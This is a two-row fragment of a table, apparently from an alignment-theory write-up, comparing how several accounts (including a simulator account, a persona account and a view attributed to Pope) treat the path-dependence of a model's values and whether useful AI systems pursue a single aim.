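| Values depend on the course of training | The same values whatever order the rewards come in | The same dispositions whatever order the text comes in, though Pope doubts that order matters much | Neither makes a definite claim |
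| Useful systems won't pursue one aim in every context | A useful agent with a single aim | The same | The simulator account agrees about base models, and the persona account allows for a single-minded character |
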